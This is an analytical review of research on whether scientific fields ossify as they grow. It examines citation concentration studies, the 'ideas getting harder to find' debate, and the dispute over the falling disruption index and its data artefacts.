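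An author ranks the papers by how good they look, which depends on their quality, fit with the author's topic, citations so far and some random error. The author then reads the top 120, learns their true quality, and cites those that meet a personal standard. Any remaining places in the reference list go to papers that support the author's argument, whether or not the author has read them, with some preference for papers that look good. Bao and Teplitskiy matched the spread of quality to reviewers' ratings at ICML, a machine-learning conference, to make it realistic.

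The table shows what happened when they changed one setting at a time. Churn is the number of papers each author cites that the previous author did not.

| Change | Correlation of citations with quality | Churn | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature grows from 200 to 800 papers | 0.95 to 0.74 | 22.5 to 28.4 | 0.49 to 0.64 |
| Authors read 150 papers instead of 50 | 0.79 to 0.80 | 25.5 to 26.9 | 0.63 to 0.61 |
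| Authors cite 100 papers instead of 20 | 0.68 to 0.92 | 13.1 to 60.2 | 0.70 to 0.49 |

In the simulation, citations were more unequal and a less accurate guide to quality when the literature was larger, as the overload argument predicts. This is partly because forty references can cover a fifth of a literature of 200 papers but only a twentieth of one with 800, and the number of authors stayed the same. In real fields, growth brings more authors. Reference lists have also become longer, and longer lists reduced inequality in the simulation.

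The rise in churn was surprising because Chu and Evans predicted that lists of leading papers would change less. Bao and Teplitskiy explain that a larger literature contains more good papers to choose from. With their distribution of quality, about 24 of 200 papers would score above 0.3, compared with about 94 of 800. An author with forty references could cite all 24 but would have to choose among the 94, and authors with different topics would choose differently.

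However, churn in the simulation compares the reference lists of two successive authors, which differs from measuring turnover in a canon. The two lists may differ on most papers while the same few papers remain the most cited year after year. Churn also rises automatically with the number of papers available. If authors picked their forty references at random, churn would increase from 32 to 38 as the literature grew from 200 to 800 papers. The result is therefore weak evidence against the 2021 prediction. A closer test would track the fifty most-cited papers throughout each run.

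The simulation also leaves out much of what Chu and Evans proposed. New papers never join the literature, so it can't show whether they crowd one another out. Simulated authors give citations the same weight however much there is to read, but the overload argument depends on authors relying more on fame as a field grows. When Bao and Teplitskiy gave more weight in rhetorical citing to a paper's apparent quality, which includes its citations, churn fell and inequality rose. If that weight increased as the literature grew, churn might fall.

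Two other results are harder to reconcile with the overload argument. In one, tripling the number of papers that authors could read changed almost nothing, because the extra papers had looked worse and were seldom cited. The main limit in this model is space in the reference list, so tools that help researchers read faster would do little to spread citations.

The other awkward result is that rhetorical citing weakened the canon in the simulation. It should have strengthened the canon if authors cite famous papers mainly as badges, to show where their own work belongs. Churn was more than twice as high as in versions where authors cited only for quality, and the Gini coefficient was about 30% lower, because each author needed support for a different argument. The survey by Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues supports the simulation on this point, since it linked low-influence citations with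 lightly cited papers.

### Whether ideas are harder to find

Overload and crowding both assume that good new ideas exist and fail to get attention. The main alternative is that such ideas have become harder to find. Bloom, van Reenen and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economic research that Chu and Evans cite, treat growth as the product of two quantities:

growth = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

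If growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. The doubling of computer chip density known as Moore's Law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity also fell across the industries, products and firms they studied.

One possible reason is that researchers made the easiest discoveries first. Another is what the economist Benjamin Jones called the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have more to learn before they can add to it, so they train for longer, specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams. On this view, a stable canon may do no harm, because it could be the foundation that everyone in a mature field has to learn.

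Changes in reference lists are consistent with this explanation, but also with others. In *Research Explosion*, He, Sun and Lu (2023) examined 60.8 million papers from 1960 to 2015 and found that reference lists had grown longer and reached further back, especially in papers that went on to be well cited. Researchers may be citing older work because they need more of it, or because citing famous papers helps show where their own work belongs.

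The economic evidence is now in dispute. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) separately studied how research leads to ideas, which they measured with patents, and how ideas lead to growth. Using 45 years of data on patenting by US firms, they found that patents per unit of research spending and effort had increased on average. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in labour productivity, and this relationship was fairly steady over time. The part of growth not explained by patents declined.

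These results seriously challenge the claim that firms are running out of ideas. Firms could raise the patent count by dividing the same inventions into smaller pieces, but the steady link between patents and productivity makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. These findings are weak evidence about basic science, where few results lead to patents. *Science is getting harder* argues that discoveries there also require more resources than they used to, but it relies partly on citations and prizes, which measure recognition as well as progress.

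Other critics accept that something has slowed but propose different causes. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020), in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, blame the use of citations to evaluate scientists, which rewards incremental work over exploratory projects that are more likely to fail. Like Chu and Evans, they argue that scientists neglect promising work, but they attribute this to how institutions reward scientists rather than to the number of papers published.

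Mastroianni (2022), in *Ideas aren’t getting harder to find and anyone who tells you otherwise*, argues that old discoveries look easy only in hindsight. In the 1890s, shortly before relativity and quantum theory, prominent physicists believed little remained except more precise measurement. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that the easy ideas are gone, but it doesn't explain why sustaining Moore's Law now takes so many more researchers.

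### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The burden of knowledge depends on everything a field has learned so far, while overload and crowding depend on how much it publishes now. Fields whose output has fallen could therefore be especially useful for telling these explanations apart. If a field published 10,000 papers a year for two decades and then dropped to 5,000, its accumulated literature would keep growing. Chu and Evans' theory predicts that new papers would find it easier to enter the canon, whereas the burden of knowledge gives no reason to expect this. Researchers would have to correct for the fact that rankings vary more by chance when there are fewer citations, and for the possibility that the field shrank because it had run out of ideas.

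He and colleagues came close to this comparison. They found that in 15 of 20 fields, papers received fewer citations in their first five years as the total number of publications grew, after accounting for differences in their reference lists. But they used the total for all of science, which is the same for every paper published in a given year, so they can't separate the effect of more papers from anything else that changed over time. Researchers could run a better test with Chu and Evans' data by adding up each subject's past output and including it in the regression alongside the subject's current size.

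Experts could also look directly for good work that readers have missed, by comparing recent, little-cited papers with canonical ones without seeing authors, journals or citation counts. If they judged many of the obscure papers to be just as valuable, that would support overload or crowding. If they found very few, that would suggest good ideas are scarce. Randomly promoting some new papers would be less conclusive, because preferential attachment could give even a mediocre paper a lasting advantage once promotion had brought it some early citations.

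The timing of a slowdown could help test Bhattacharya and Packalen's explanation. If citation-based rewards are responsible, exploratory work should decline when universities and funders start using them, in small fields as well as large ones. If the volume of papers is responsible, the decline should be greatest where annual output grew most, even among fields that adopted the same rewards at the same time.

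## The dispute over whether citations are concentrating

If growing fields push readers towards famous papers, citations should have become more concentrated as science expanded. Researchers have been measuring this since 2008 and have reported rising, falling and stable concentration, often using the same database. They initially disagreed about the effect of the internet on citations, rather than the effect of field size.

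### Online journals and the first measurements

In 2008 the sociologist James Evans, later Chu's co-author, reported in the journal *Science* that online access had narrowed what scholars cite. According to a University of Chicago release, *Electronic Research Publications* (2008), he used a database of over 34 million articles to compare the spread of online access between 1998 and 2005 with citations going back to 1945. As more issues came online, scholars cited fewer articles, and those were newer and more often in prominent journals. The effect was strongest in the life sciences and weaker in business and law. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2008), a blog about academic publishing, scholars cited 14% fewer distinct articles for each additional year of a journal that was available online. Total citations did not fall, so the articles still cited received more citations each.

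Evans thought the cause was how people search. Someone leafing through printed volumes sees many titles by accident, while a search engine returns a short list, ordered partly by what earlier users chose. In the Scholarly Kitchen post, Phil Davis agreed that these tools encourage herding, but thought that faster agreement on what matters might mean science was working efficiently. Open Access News (2008) compared Evans's result with a study by Eger, who had found that better access greatly increased the number of articles researchers requested. Both findings could be true if researchers look at more papers but cite fewer.

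Larivière, Gingras and Archambault made the main reply in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (2008). They counted the citations that each of more than 27 million papers in Web of Science received in its first two years and in its first five. By their measures, citations had become less concentrated.

| Field | Papers cited within two years, 2005 | Papers that received 80% of citations, 1990 | Papers that received 80% of citations, 2005 |
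|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 80% | 24% | 33% |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 60% | 23% | 28% |
| Social sciences | 55% | 19% | 28% |

Early in the twentieth century, only 10% to 20% of papers received a citation that soon. The humanities were an exception, probably because scholars there mostly cite books. In 2005, 7.2% of humanities papers received 80% of the citations, and there was no clear trend. In medicine and in the natural sciences and engineering, the spread of citations was interrupted by a period of growing concentration from the 1960s until about 1990. That covers more than half of the period that Chu and Evans later studied.

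Larivière and colleagues did not measure online access, and they conceded that their data could not directly disprove that it had an effect. They argued that because most journals were online by then, an effect that did not appear in the totals must be either marginal or an artefact. This doesn't quite follow, because something else could have been spreading citations at the same time and masking the effect.

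One candidate is citation inflation, the growth in the total supply of citations as papers multiply and reference lists lengthen. Pan, Petersen and colleagues (2016), in *The Memory of Science*, estimated that the supply grows by 5.6% a year in the natural sciences, doubling about every 12 years. Because of this growth, a larger share of papers will receive at least one citation even if every author becomes somewhat more inclined to cite famous papers.

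### Uncited papers and the direction of counting

Larivière and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the measure Evans had used. Competition authorities use it to judge how concentrated a market is. For citations, it is the sum of the squares of each paper's share of the total, so it equals 1 if a single paper has every citation. The index fell throughout the century, except during the two world wars and a few years at the end of the 1980s.

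That result is less informative than it looks because the index depends on the number of papers as well as on how equally they are cited. It is 0.1 if ten papers share the citations equally and 0.01 if a hundred do. Larivière and colleagues acknowledged that the index's long fall simply reflected the growing number of papers.

A more important difference between the studies is the direction in which they count. Larivière and colleagues mainly counted forward, taking the papers published in a given year and counting the citations they later received. The alternative is to count backward, taking all the references made in a given year and seeing which papers they cite. Counting backward leaves out papers that nobody cited unless the researcher adds them back, while counting forward includes them automatically.

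Suppose, for example, that a field has ten papers, and citations to them double from 20 in one year to 40 in a later year. In the first year, four papers receive 10, 5, 3 and 2 citations, and the other six receive none. In the later year, the same four receive 22, 6, 4 and 2, and the other six receive one each.

| Measure | First year | Later year | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, all ten papers | 0.73 | 0.61 | More equal |
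| Gini coefficient, cited papers only | 0.33 | 0.61 | Less equal |
| Citation share of the top paper | 50% | 55% | Less equal |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 0.345 | 0.341 | Almost unchanged |

The two Gini coefficients differ because of the six obscure papers. When these papers go from no citations to one, they reduce inequality among all ten papers. But they also join the group of cited papers at the very bottom, which raises inequality within that group. Both coefficients are correct, but neither shows that the top paper's lead has grown.

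Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, found the same reversal in real data. They used papers published between 1980 and 2020 in journals that Web of Science had indexed throughout, so that newly added journals could not affect the trend. With uncited papers included, the Gini coefficient fell by 5% to 8%, whether they counted forward or backward. Without uncited papers, it fell by at most 2.5% when they counted forward but rose by 4% to 7% when they counted backward. These choices largely explain how researchers could use the same database and reach opposite conclusions.

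In Web of Science, excluding self-citations, the proportion of papers still uncited after ten years fell from 34% for those published in 1980 to 11% for those published in 2010. Kozlowski and colleagues traced much of the decline to the growth of research in Europe and Asia, because researchers there account for many of the citations to papers that would otherwise have none. Pan and colleagues had also found that citation inequality fell less when they excluded uncited papers.

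Kozlowski and colleagues recommend counting citations forward from publication and including uncited papers, which are part of the scientific record and which journal editors thought worth publishing. This works well for finding out how many papers get noticed, but poorly for studying a canon, because a paper that goes from no citations to one has not displaced anything. The top of their distribution is more relevant, and it shows that the most cited new papers did not gain share. With citations counted over two years, the top 1% of papers consistently received about 10% of citations, while the share of the top 5% fell from 34% to 30% and that of the top 10% from 50% to 44%.

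Counting only the citations a paper receives in its first few years also leaves out most of the canon. Molecular biology's 1976 protein-test paper may receive thousands of citations in 2005, but a count of citations to papers published in 2005 includes none of them. Old papers could therefore take a growing share of all references without changing the distribution among new papers. Larivière and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index from references and reported that it was at its lowest in 2007, but that index falls as the number of papers grows.

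### Correcting for growing totals

Even a fixed way of counting can be misleading when the number of citations keeps rising. If 1,000 papers receive 500 citations between them, at most half can be cited, but if they receive 5,000, all of them can be. The proportion of papers that are cited can therefore rise even if authors choose what to cite in exactly the same way as before.

This helps explain why the Gini coefficient fell in the fixed-inequality simulation by Kim and colleagues. They divided simulated papers into a top 1%, a next 9%, a next 20% and a remaining 70%, and made each paper four times as likely to receive a citation as a paper in the group below, so a paper in the top group was 64 times as likely to receive one as a paper in the bottom group. The numbers of papers and citations followed the real figures for 1996 to 2014. The simulated coefficient fell much as the real one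 did, so growth alone was enough to make citations appear more evenly spread.

For the real data, Kim and colleagues chose papers and citations at random from each year until the totals matched those of 1996, then recalculated the measures. The fall in the Gini coefficient almost disappeared in the social sciences and in mathematics and computer science, and it disappeared completely in the humanities. A clear decline remained only in health, and it ended around 2005. Inequality in health had risen since 2007 by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is more sensitive to the very top of the distribution. Kim and colleagues concluded that science had neither narrowed, as Evans claimed, nor broadened, as Larivière and colleagues claimed.

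Kim and colleagues disagree with Kozlowski and colleagues partly about what concentration means. The fall in uncited papers is real, and correcting it away would make little sense when measuring how many papers receive some recognition. But the correction is necessary for measuring whether authors have changed how they distribute their attention. Chu and Evans' argument about overloaded readers concerns how authors choose what to cite, so Kim and colleagues' figures are the better test of it, at least for new papers.

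### Scientists instead of papers

The clearest evidence of rising concentration is about individual scientists. In *Global citation inequality is on the rise* (2021), Nielsen and Andersen ranked scientists by their citations and tracked the share that went to the top 1%. Their sample had about 26 million papers and 4 million authors in 118 disciplines of the natural and medical sciences, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Research literature increasingly dominated by a few 'elite researchers'*. The top 1%'s share rose from 14% in 2000 to 21% in 2015, according to Times Higher Education's *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (2021). Kozlowski and colleagues, including Andersen, note that the increase remained after corrections for the growing number of papers and longer reference lists.

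Citations can become more concentrated among authors without becoming more concentrated among papers. Suppose ten scientists each write one paper and every paper receives ten citations, so each scientist has 10% of the total. Now suppose one of them also becomes a co-author on four of the other papers, and every paper still receives ten citations. If every co-author gets full credit, she has 50 of 140 credited citations, or 36%. If co-authors split the credit, she has 30 of 100, or 30%.

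Something like this may have happened, because collaboration and the number of authors per paper grew over the same period. Because heads of large laboratories put their names on many papers, Nielsen and Andersen report results under both ways of assigning credit. Their finding matters for power and funding in science, but it is not evidence of an ossified canon, because a leading scientist can collect citations through a stream of new papers that replace one another.

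### Growth and the ageing of leading papers

Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues tested the canon more directly in *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024). They counted all the citations made each year from 1980 to 2019 in sixteen sets of papers from the open database OpenAlex, covering subjects such as criminology, cryptography and molecular physics. In every subject, citations became more unequally distributed, and each year's fifty most-cited papers became more similar to the next year's, by a measure that combines which papers are on the list and how they rank. The papers that together received 80% of citations became a smaller fraction of the literature, and their average age rose by almost five years.

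At the same time, the proportion of papers with no citations after two years fell in all the subjects, as it had in the earlier studies. The number of distinct papers cited also grew, but more slowly than the number of citations. Across the sixteen sets, it rose in proportion to total citations to the power 0.79, so when citations doubled, the number of distinct papers cited grew by about 73%. Scientists can therefore cite more distinct papers while the average cited paper also receives more citations.

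Part of the reported ageing is probably an artefact. The data contain only papers published from 1980 onwards, so a leading paper in 1985 could be at most five years old, while one in 2015 could be 35. The average age could therefore rise even if citing habits never changed. The early lists of leading papers also contained only recent work, whose citations change quickly, which would make those lists less stable. Pan and colleagues provide some independent evidence of ageing. They found that the share of references to works between about 6 and 50 years old had grown by 25% on average since 1965, while the shares going to the newest and the very oldest works had fallen. This contradicts Evans' suggestion that scholars were turning to ever newer papers.

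Houssard and colleagues also asked whether growth causes these changes. In their data, inequality had risen more in subjects whose annual output grew faster. To isolate the effect of growth, they ran simulations of a literature that differed only in growth rate. Each new paper makes ten references. On average, eight go to already cited papers by preferential attachment, and two go to randomly chosen uncited papers, which can no longer be cited if they remain uncited for about two years. In simulations with faster growth, citations became more unequal and the list of leading papers became more stable.

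When output grows quickly, many new papers share the references reserved for uncited work, so each is less likely to get the first citation it needs to attract more. Most of the references in new papers go to established papers, which already have citations. Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2026) conclude in the published version of *The gerontocracy of science* that exponential growth alone can produce this pattern.

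However, the simulation doesn't separate growth rate from field size, measured by annual output. Every simulated literature starts with 150 new papers a year. When each has accumulated 5,000 papers, one with no growth in annual output still publishes 150 a year, while one with the fastest growth rate publishes about 1,900. The leading papers in the larger field receive many more citations a year, which alone would make their ranking steadier, since chance matters less when counts are high. The fastest simulated growth rate, about 65% a year, is also far above the 15% of the fastest-growing real subject.

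### What remains of the claim, and whether size matters

Across the literature as a whole, including old papers, attention lasts longer than it used to, and the most-cited papers change less from year to year. This pattern is closer to ossification than to concentration, and random variation in citation counts still accounts for an unknown part of it. The broad claim that scientists cite an ever smaller set of papers is wrong. There is also no good evidence that citations to newly published papers have become much more unequal, since their distribution has been fairly stable after correction for growth.

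It is less certain whether the surviving pattern depends on field size. Kim and colleagues compared health, the social sciences, and mathematics and computer science after standardizing each to 30,000 papers and 30,000 citations a year. Health had published more than four times as many papers as the social sciences, yet after this adjustment their Gini coefficients were similar. Measures of concentration among the most cited papers were slightly higher in health than in the social sciences, but they were also slightly higher in mathematics and computer science, which is much smaller than health. Any effect of field size on how citations spread among new papers is weak at this scale. However, the comparison covers only three very broad fields, and its two-year citation count leaves out nearly all of the canon.

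Houssard and colleagues can't settle whether size affects concentration either, because they chose most of their sets to be of similar size. The evidence that citations concentrate more as fields grow therefore comes mainly from Chu and Evans' own figures, such as the growing share of citations that go to the top papers in electrical engineering. Those figures count citations to papers of every age, as a study of the canon should, but without Kim and colleagues' correction they can't show how much of the rise comes from growth in volume.

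## The falling disruption index and its critics

The steepest declines in Chu and Evans's 2021 study were in scores on the disruption index. A work scores high when later papers cite it without citing its sources. The best-known claim based on the index is about time rather than field size. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) reported that average scores had fallen sharply since 1945 in every broad area of science. Critics attribute most of this fall to missing data and longer reference lists, which could also have affected the 2021 results.

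### The decline since 1945

Park and colleagues analysed 24.7 million Web of Science papers from 1945 to 2010, along with 3.9 million US patents. They counted only citations from the first five years after publication. By this measure, Watson and Crick's paper on DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Kohn and Sham, which used established theorems to develop a method for calculating electronic structure, scores −0.22, although the work in both papers won Nobel Prizes.

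The table gives the average scores for two areas of science and two of technology.

| Area | First year | Average in first year | Average in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in the social sciences | 1945 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Papers in the physical sciences | 1945 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Patents in computers and communications | 1980 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Patents in drugs and medicine | 1980 | 0.38 | 0.03 |

Scores fell fastest in the early decades. Four other databases, with about 20 million papers between them, showed a similar decline.

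The ratio of different words to total words in each year's titles also fell, by 76.5% to 88% depending on the area. That ratio tends to fall as the amount of text grows, because common words repeat, and the number of titles grew enormously. Common verbs changed too, from words such as "produce", "determine" and "measure" in 1950 to "improve", "enhance" and "associate" in 2010. This change is harder to explain by the number of titles, though fashions in writing them could account for some of it.

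The number of papers with very high scores hardly changed, so these papers became a smaller share of a growing literature. Park and colleagues concluded that major breakthroughs continue even as the average paper becomes less disruptive.

They attribute the decline partly to scientists' use of a narrower range of earlier knowledge. Scientists increasingly cite the same works as one another, their own papers, and older research, and regressions linked all three habits to lower disruption scores. They doubt that scientists have simply used up the easy discoveries, because it seems unlikely that every field would do so at a similar rate. However, errors in a shared database or longer reference lists across fields would also produce similar declines everywhere.

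In one of their regressions, papers tended to be more disruptive when their field had accumulated more papers, while patents tended to be less disruptive. The result for papers fits poorly with the burden of knowledge theory, which predicts that disruptive work gets harder as knowledge accumulates. It is also the opposite of what Chu and Evans found, although they measured a field's annual output rather than its accumulated papers.

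### Papers with no recorded references

If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't count any later paper as citing the same sources, so *j* and *k* are both zero and the formula reduces to *i*/*i*. The paper scores exactly 1 if anyone cites it, and has no score if nobody does. A few such papers can raise an average considerably. Suppose 30% of one year's scored papers have no recorded references and the rest score zero. The average is 0.30. If the share later falls to 5%, the average drops to 0.05, even though papers with references are no less disruptive.

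Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that artefacts in the data drove the measured decline. In the original data they found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a disruption score of exactly 1. A bug in the plotting software had left these out of the published histograms, but the averages included them. Without them, the decline in scores almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

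Holst and colleagues used SciSciNet, an open database, to find out why so many papers scored 1. They found that 97% of these papers had no recorded references, and that such papers became rarer over time. They then checked the original documents for random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references, which the database had missed. On this account, the average fell mostly because databases became more complete.

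The original study's checks for changes in citation practices could not detect this problem. One check was a regression that controlled for the number of references with a straight line, which can't fit the jump from scores near 0 to a score of exactly 1 when the number of references reaches zero. When Holst and colleagues added a separate term for papers with no references, the share of variation that the regression explained rose from 15% to 95% for papers in SciSciNet. The estimated fall in scores between 1944 and 2011 shrank from 0.16 to 0.04. For patents, the estimated fall between 1980 and 2010 shrank from 0.37 to 0.16.

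Another check compared the real scores with scores from networks with randomly shuffled citations. Shuffling did not change the number of references in each paper, so a paper with none still scored 1. The shuffled networks therefore showed almost the same decline as the real one.

### The reply, and the exchange in Nature

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They criticised the use of SciSciNet, in which the proportion of works without references is almost three times as high as in their own data. They matched most of the critics' sample to another database and found that 20% of the matched works were not research. These works included editorials, obituaries, children's books and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Their share of the sample fell from 40% in 1945 to 8% in 2010, which could itself have produced the decline in works without references.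 The 2023 study had excluded such works.

They also followed up on the sample of 100 papers. Web of Science contained 48 of them. It had references for 45 of those 48, and the 2023 study had excluded the other three. The critics' sample is therefore weak evidence of errors in the original data. But the follow-up doesn't explain the 972,161 papers in Web of Science that scored 1, and removing those flattened most of the trend.

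Park and colleagues say some of these papers belong in the analysis because they opened new areas and had little to cite. Their examples include the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum entanglement and Gabor's paper introducing holography. But any paper without references scores 1 once somebody cites it, so even if every empty reference list were genuine, the score would not distinguish Gabor's paper from a minor technical note.

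The strongest part of the reply is a new regression that includes the critics' extra term for papers without references. Average scores in Web of Science still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. The fall for patents was 0.155, almost identical to the critics' estimate. Park and colleagues compare the 0.082 with the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131. They add that an increase of that size would move a median paper to the 93rd percentile. This is partly because most scores are very close to zero, so a small change moves a paper past many others.

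The two sides' regressions are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. In both, the disruption index still declines after the correction, but by much less than the original falls of 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences.

Nature published the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026. By then the critique had a more cautious title, "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption". In a statement, Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where most of the critics work, said that almost all of the decline disappears after correction, but that this doesn't mean science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, said that the decline remained large and that more than 100 studies had documented falling disruptiveness.

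The critics could not simply rerun the Web of Science analysis because the database is not open, so they reconstructed it. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, Funk says they did so improperly, while Holst maintains that the critique holds for Web of Science too.

Many of the supporting studies use the same index and could share its faults, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems. Two other points in the reply are stronger. Some of the studies use no citation data, although several of these concern firms and products rather than science. Others found rising disruption in young or fast-changing fields such as artificial intelligence and fetal surgery, which would be unexpected if the decline were purely mechanical. Rising disruption in a field growing as fast as AI would also be hard to reconcile with the theory that growth itself holds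 new ideas back.

### Citation inflation and longer reference lists

The other main criticism is based on citation inflation and would apply even if every database were perfect. In *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023) estimate that the supply of citations across Web of Science grew by about 5.1% a year, with 3.3 percentage points from additional papers and 1.8 from longer reference lists. In another large database, the average paper had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s.

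A longer reference list is more likely to include a highly cited work, which tends to raise *k*, the number of later papers that cite any work on the list but not the focal paper. The earlier example, with *i* = 6, *j* = 2 and *k* = 12, scored 0.2. If a longer list raises *k* to 32, the score halves to 4/40, or 0.1, even though the same eight papers cite the focal paper in the same way.

Petersen and colleagues rearrange the formula to separate the two parts:

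D = [(*i* − *j*)/(*i* + *j*)] / [1 + *k*/(*i* + *j*)].

The top part is always between −1 and 1, and in the example it stays at 0.5. The bottom part has no upper limit, and here it rises from 2.5 to 5. They argue that as science grows, *k* increases with both the number of later papers and the length of their reference lists, while *i* + *j* increases only with the number of papers. The ratio *k*/(*i* + *j*) should therefore grow roughly in line with the average number of references and push scores towards zero.

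In a regression on 3 million papers from 1990 to 2009, disruption scores fell by about 0.06 as the number of references rose from 5 to 50, with other factors held constant. The regression used logarithms, so the actual rise in the average number of references, from 9 to 23, would correspond to a fall of about 0.024. That is small compared with the original declines, but not compared with the decline that remained after the correction for missing references. The regressions on both sides of that dispute already control for the number of references, but only linearly, so they may not remove the whole effect.

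Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts*, looked for a natural experiment in the journal *PNAS*. Between 2011 and 2015, the journal published both ordinary articles and PNAS Plus articles, which were online, longer and had longer reference lists. Petersen and colleagues report that the comparison supports their argument. However, the longer articles may also have differed in content, since some kinds of research need more space.

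They also found a flaw in how the 2023 study corrected for inflation. One version of the correction subtracted the number of references in a paper from its *k*. If a paper has 20 references and a different set of 100 later papers cites each one, *k* could be as high as 2,000, and subtracting 20 makes almost no difference.

In a further regression on 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 that controlled for these problems, the change over time was too small to matter. Scores rose slightly between 2005 and 2015. This doesn't directly contradict the steep early decline, because the data begin fifty years later. The study has since appeared in the *Journal of Informetrics* as Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*.

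In their reply, Park and colleagues left *k* out of the formula, which removes the most obvious problem, and also excluded papers without references. The average paper's score still fell by 16 percentile points between 1945 and 2010 in Web of Science and by nearly 10 in SciSciNet. This version of the index stayed flat in shuffled networks, which they take as evidence that the decline in the real networks is not an artefact.

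But longer reference lists can also raise *j*, because two long lists are more likely to have a work in common. Suppose researchers in a specialty choose references at random from 500 relevant papers. If a focal paper has 9 references, and a later paper cites it along with 9 other works, the chance that they share at least one reference is about 15%. If both numbers rise to 23, the chance is about 67%. Most papers that cite the focal paper would then count towards *j* instead of *i*, and its score would probably be negative.

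The shuffled networks can't rule this out. Shuffling spreads citations over millions of papers from every field, so two reference lists hardly ever overlap, whether they have 9 references or 23. In a real specialism, growth in the number of papers to cite would offset some of the effect of longer lists. But the chance of overlap rises roughly with the square of the list length, so the number of papers would have to become about 6.5 times as large to cancel the effect. At 3.3% a year, it would grow less than fourfold in forty years.

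### How this affects the 2021 study

Some of these criticisms don't apply to Chu and Evans, because they did not use average scores. One of their measures was the share of papers with a score above zero, which fell from 49% in fields publishing 1,000 papers a year to 13% in fields publishing 100,000. A score is above zero whenever *i* is greater than *j*, whatever the value of *k*, so citation inflation can't affect this measure through *k*, but it can through *j*. Petersen and colleagues add that self-citation also raises *j*, since authors who cite their own earlier paper often cite its sources again.

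Reference lists have grown longer over time, and most very large fields are recent. Part of the fall from 49% to 13% could therefore come from comparing recent papers with older ones. The comparison would be more convincing if it used papers from the same year with equally long reference lists.

Their other measure was the share of papers scoring above 0.0256, the cutoff for the top 5% of the whole dataset. Whether a paper clears this cutoff depends on *k* as well as *j*. With *i* = 6 and *j* = 2, a paper stays above it as long as *k* is at most 148. If a paper cites a standard laboratory method that 10,000 later papers also cite, *i* would have to exceed *j* by more than 256 for the paper to score above the cutoff.

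The most famous papers in a large field have far more citations than those in a small one, so a new paper that cites them will have a larger *k* even if its reference list is the same length. This could explain much of the drop in the share above the cutoff, from 8.8% to 0.6%. If so, the drop partly repeats the finding that large fields have heavily cited canons, rather than adding independent evidence about new ideas.

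Missing references are probably less of a problem for Chu and Evans's 2021 study, judging by its cutoff. In that study's data, a score of 0.0256 was enough to reach the 95th percentile. In the 2023 study's data, 4.3% of papers scored 1, and it took roughly 0.08 to reach the 93rd percentile. If the 2021 study had included papers without references and scored them as 1, its cutoff would probably have been higher, although differences in how long each study counted citations could also affect it.

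Researchers commonly leave such papers out. For example, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2023) used only papers with at least one citation and one recorded reference when they checked *SciSciNet*'s disruption scores against earlier findings. If Chu and Evans' data did include such papers, at about 4.3% of the total, they could account for only a small part of the fall from 49% to 13%, unless they were heavily concentrated in small fields. They could affect the share above the cutoff much more, because they would make up most of the papers there.

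Excluding papers with no references doesn't correct for incomplete reference lists. If a database records only five of a paper's twenty references, later papers that cite some of the other fifteen but none of the five won't count towards *j* or *k*, and the paper will look more disruptive than it is. Such gaps are probably more common in older records, which come from years when most fields were smaller.

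The share of papers with positive scores seems to have fallen over time even when papers without references are excluded. On a measure that records only whether a score is above zero, Park and colleagues found that the average percentile fell by 7.5 points in Web of Science and by about 4 in SciSciNet. This gives some support to the first of Chu and Evans' two measures, but it concerns change over time rather than field size, and longer reference lists may still have affected the result through *j*.

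### Disruptive papers in large subfields of physics

*Disruptive papers in science are losing impact* (Zeng, Fan and colleagues, 2023) examined 482,566 physics papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. In the late 1950s, papers with higher disruption scores tended to receive more citations in their first five years than other papers, but by the early 2000s they tended to receive fewer. The same shift appeared in five other areas, including chemistry and computer science.

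Zeng and colleagues then compared subfields, using codes that authors choose to describe their papers. The correlation between citations and disruption was lower in subfields with more papers, and the more disruptive papers in large subfields tended to have fewer citations than average. They suggest that physicists with too much to read choose papers by citation count, which is close to the overload argument. However, they measured a subfield's size by all the papers that use its code, not by the number published in a year.

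The study is also subject to the index's problems. When Holst and colleagues removed papers with a score of 1 from their own copy of the American Physical Society data, the decline in average disruption almost disappeared there too. Zeng and colleagues repeated their analysis for papers with similar numbers of references, which should reduce the influence of papers with none, and the correlation still fell. Among such papers, disruption fell over time for highly cited papers but rose slightly for little-cited ones. This check doesn't control for the longer reference lists of the papers that cite the ones being scored, which also affect *j* and *k*.

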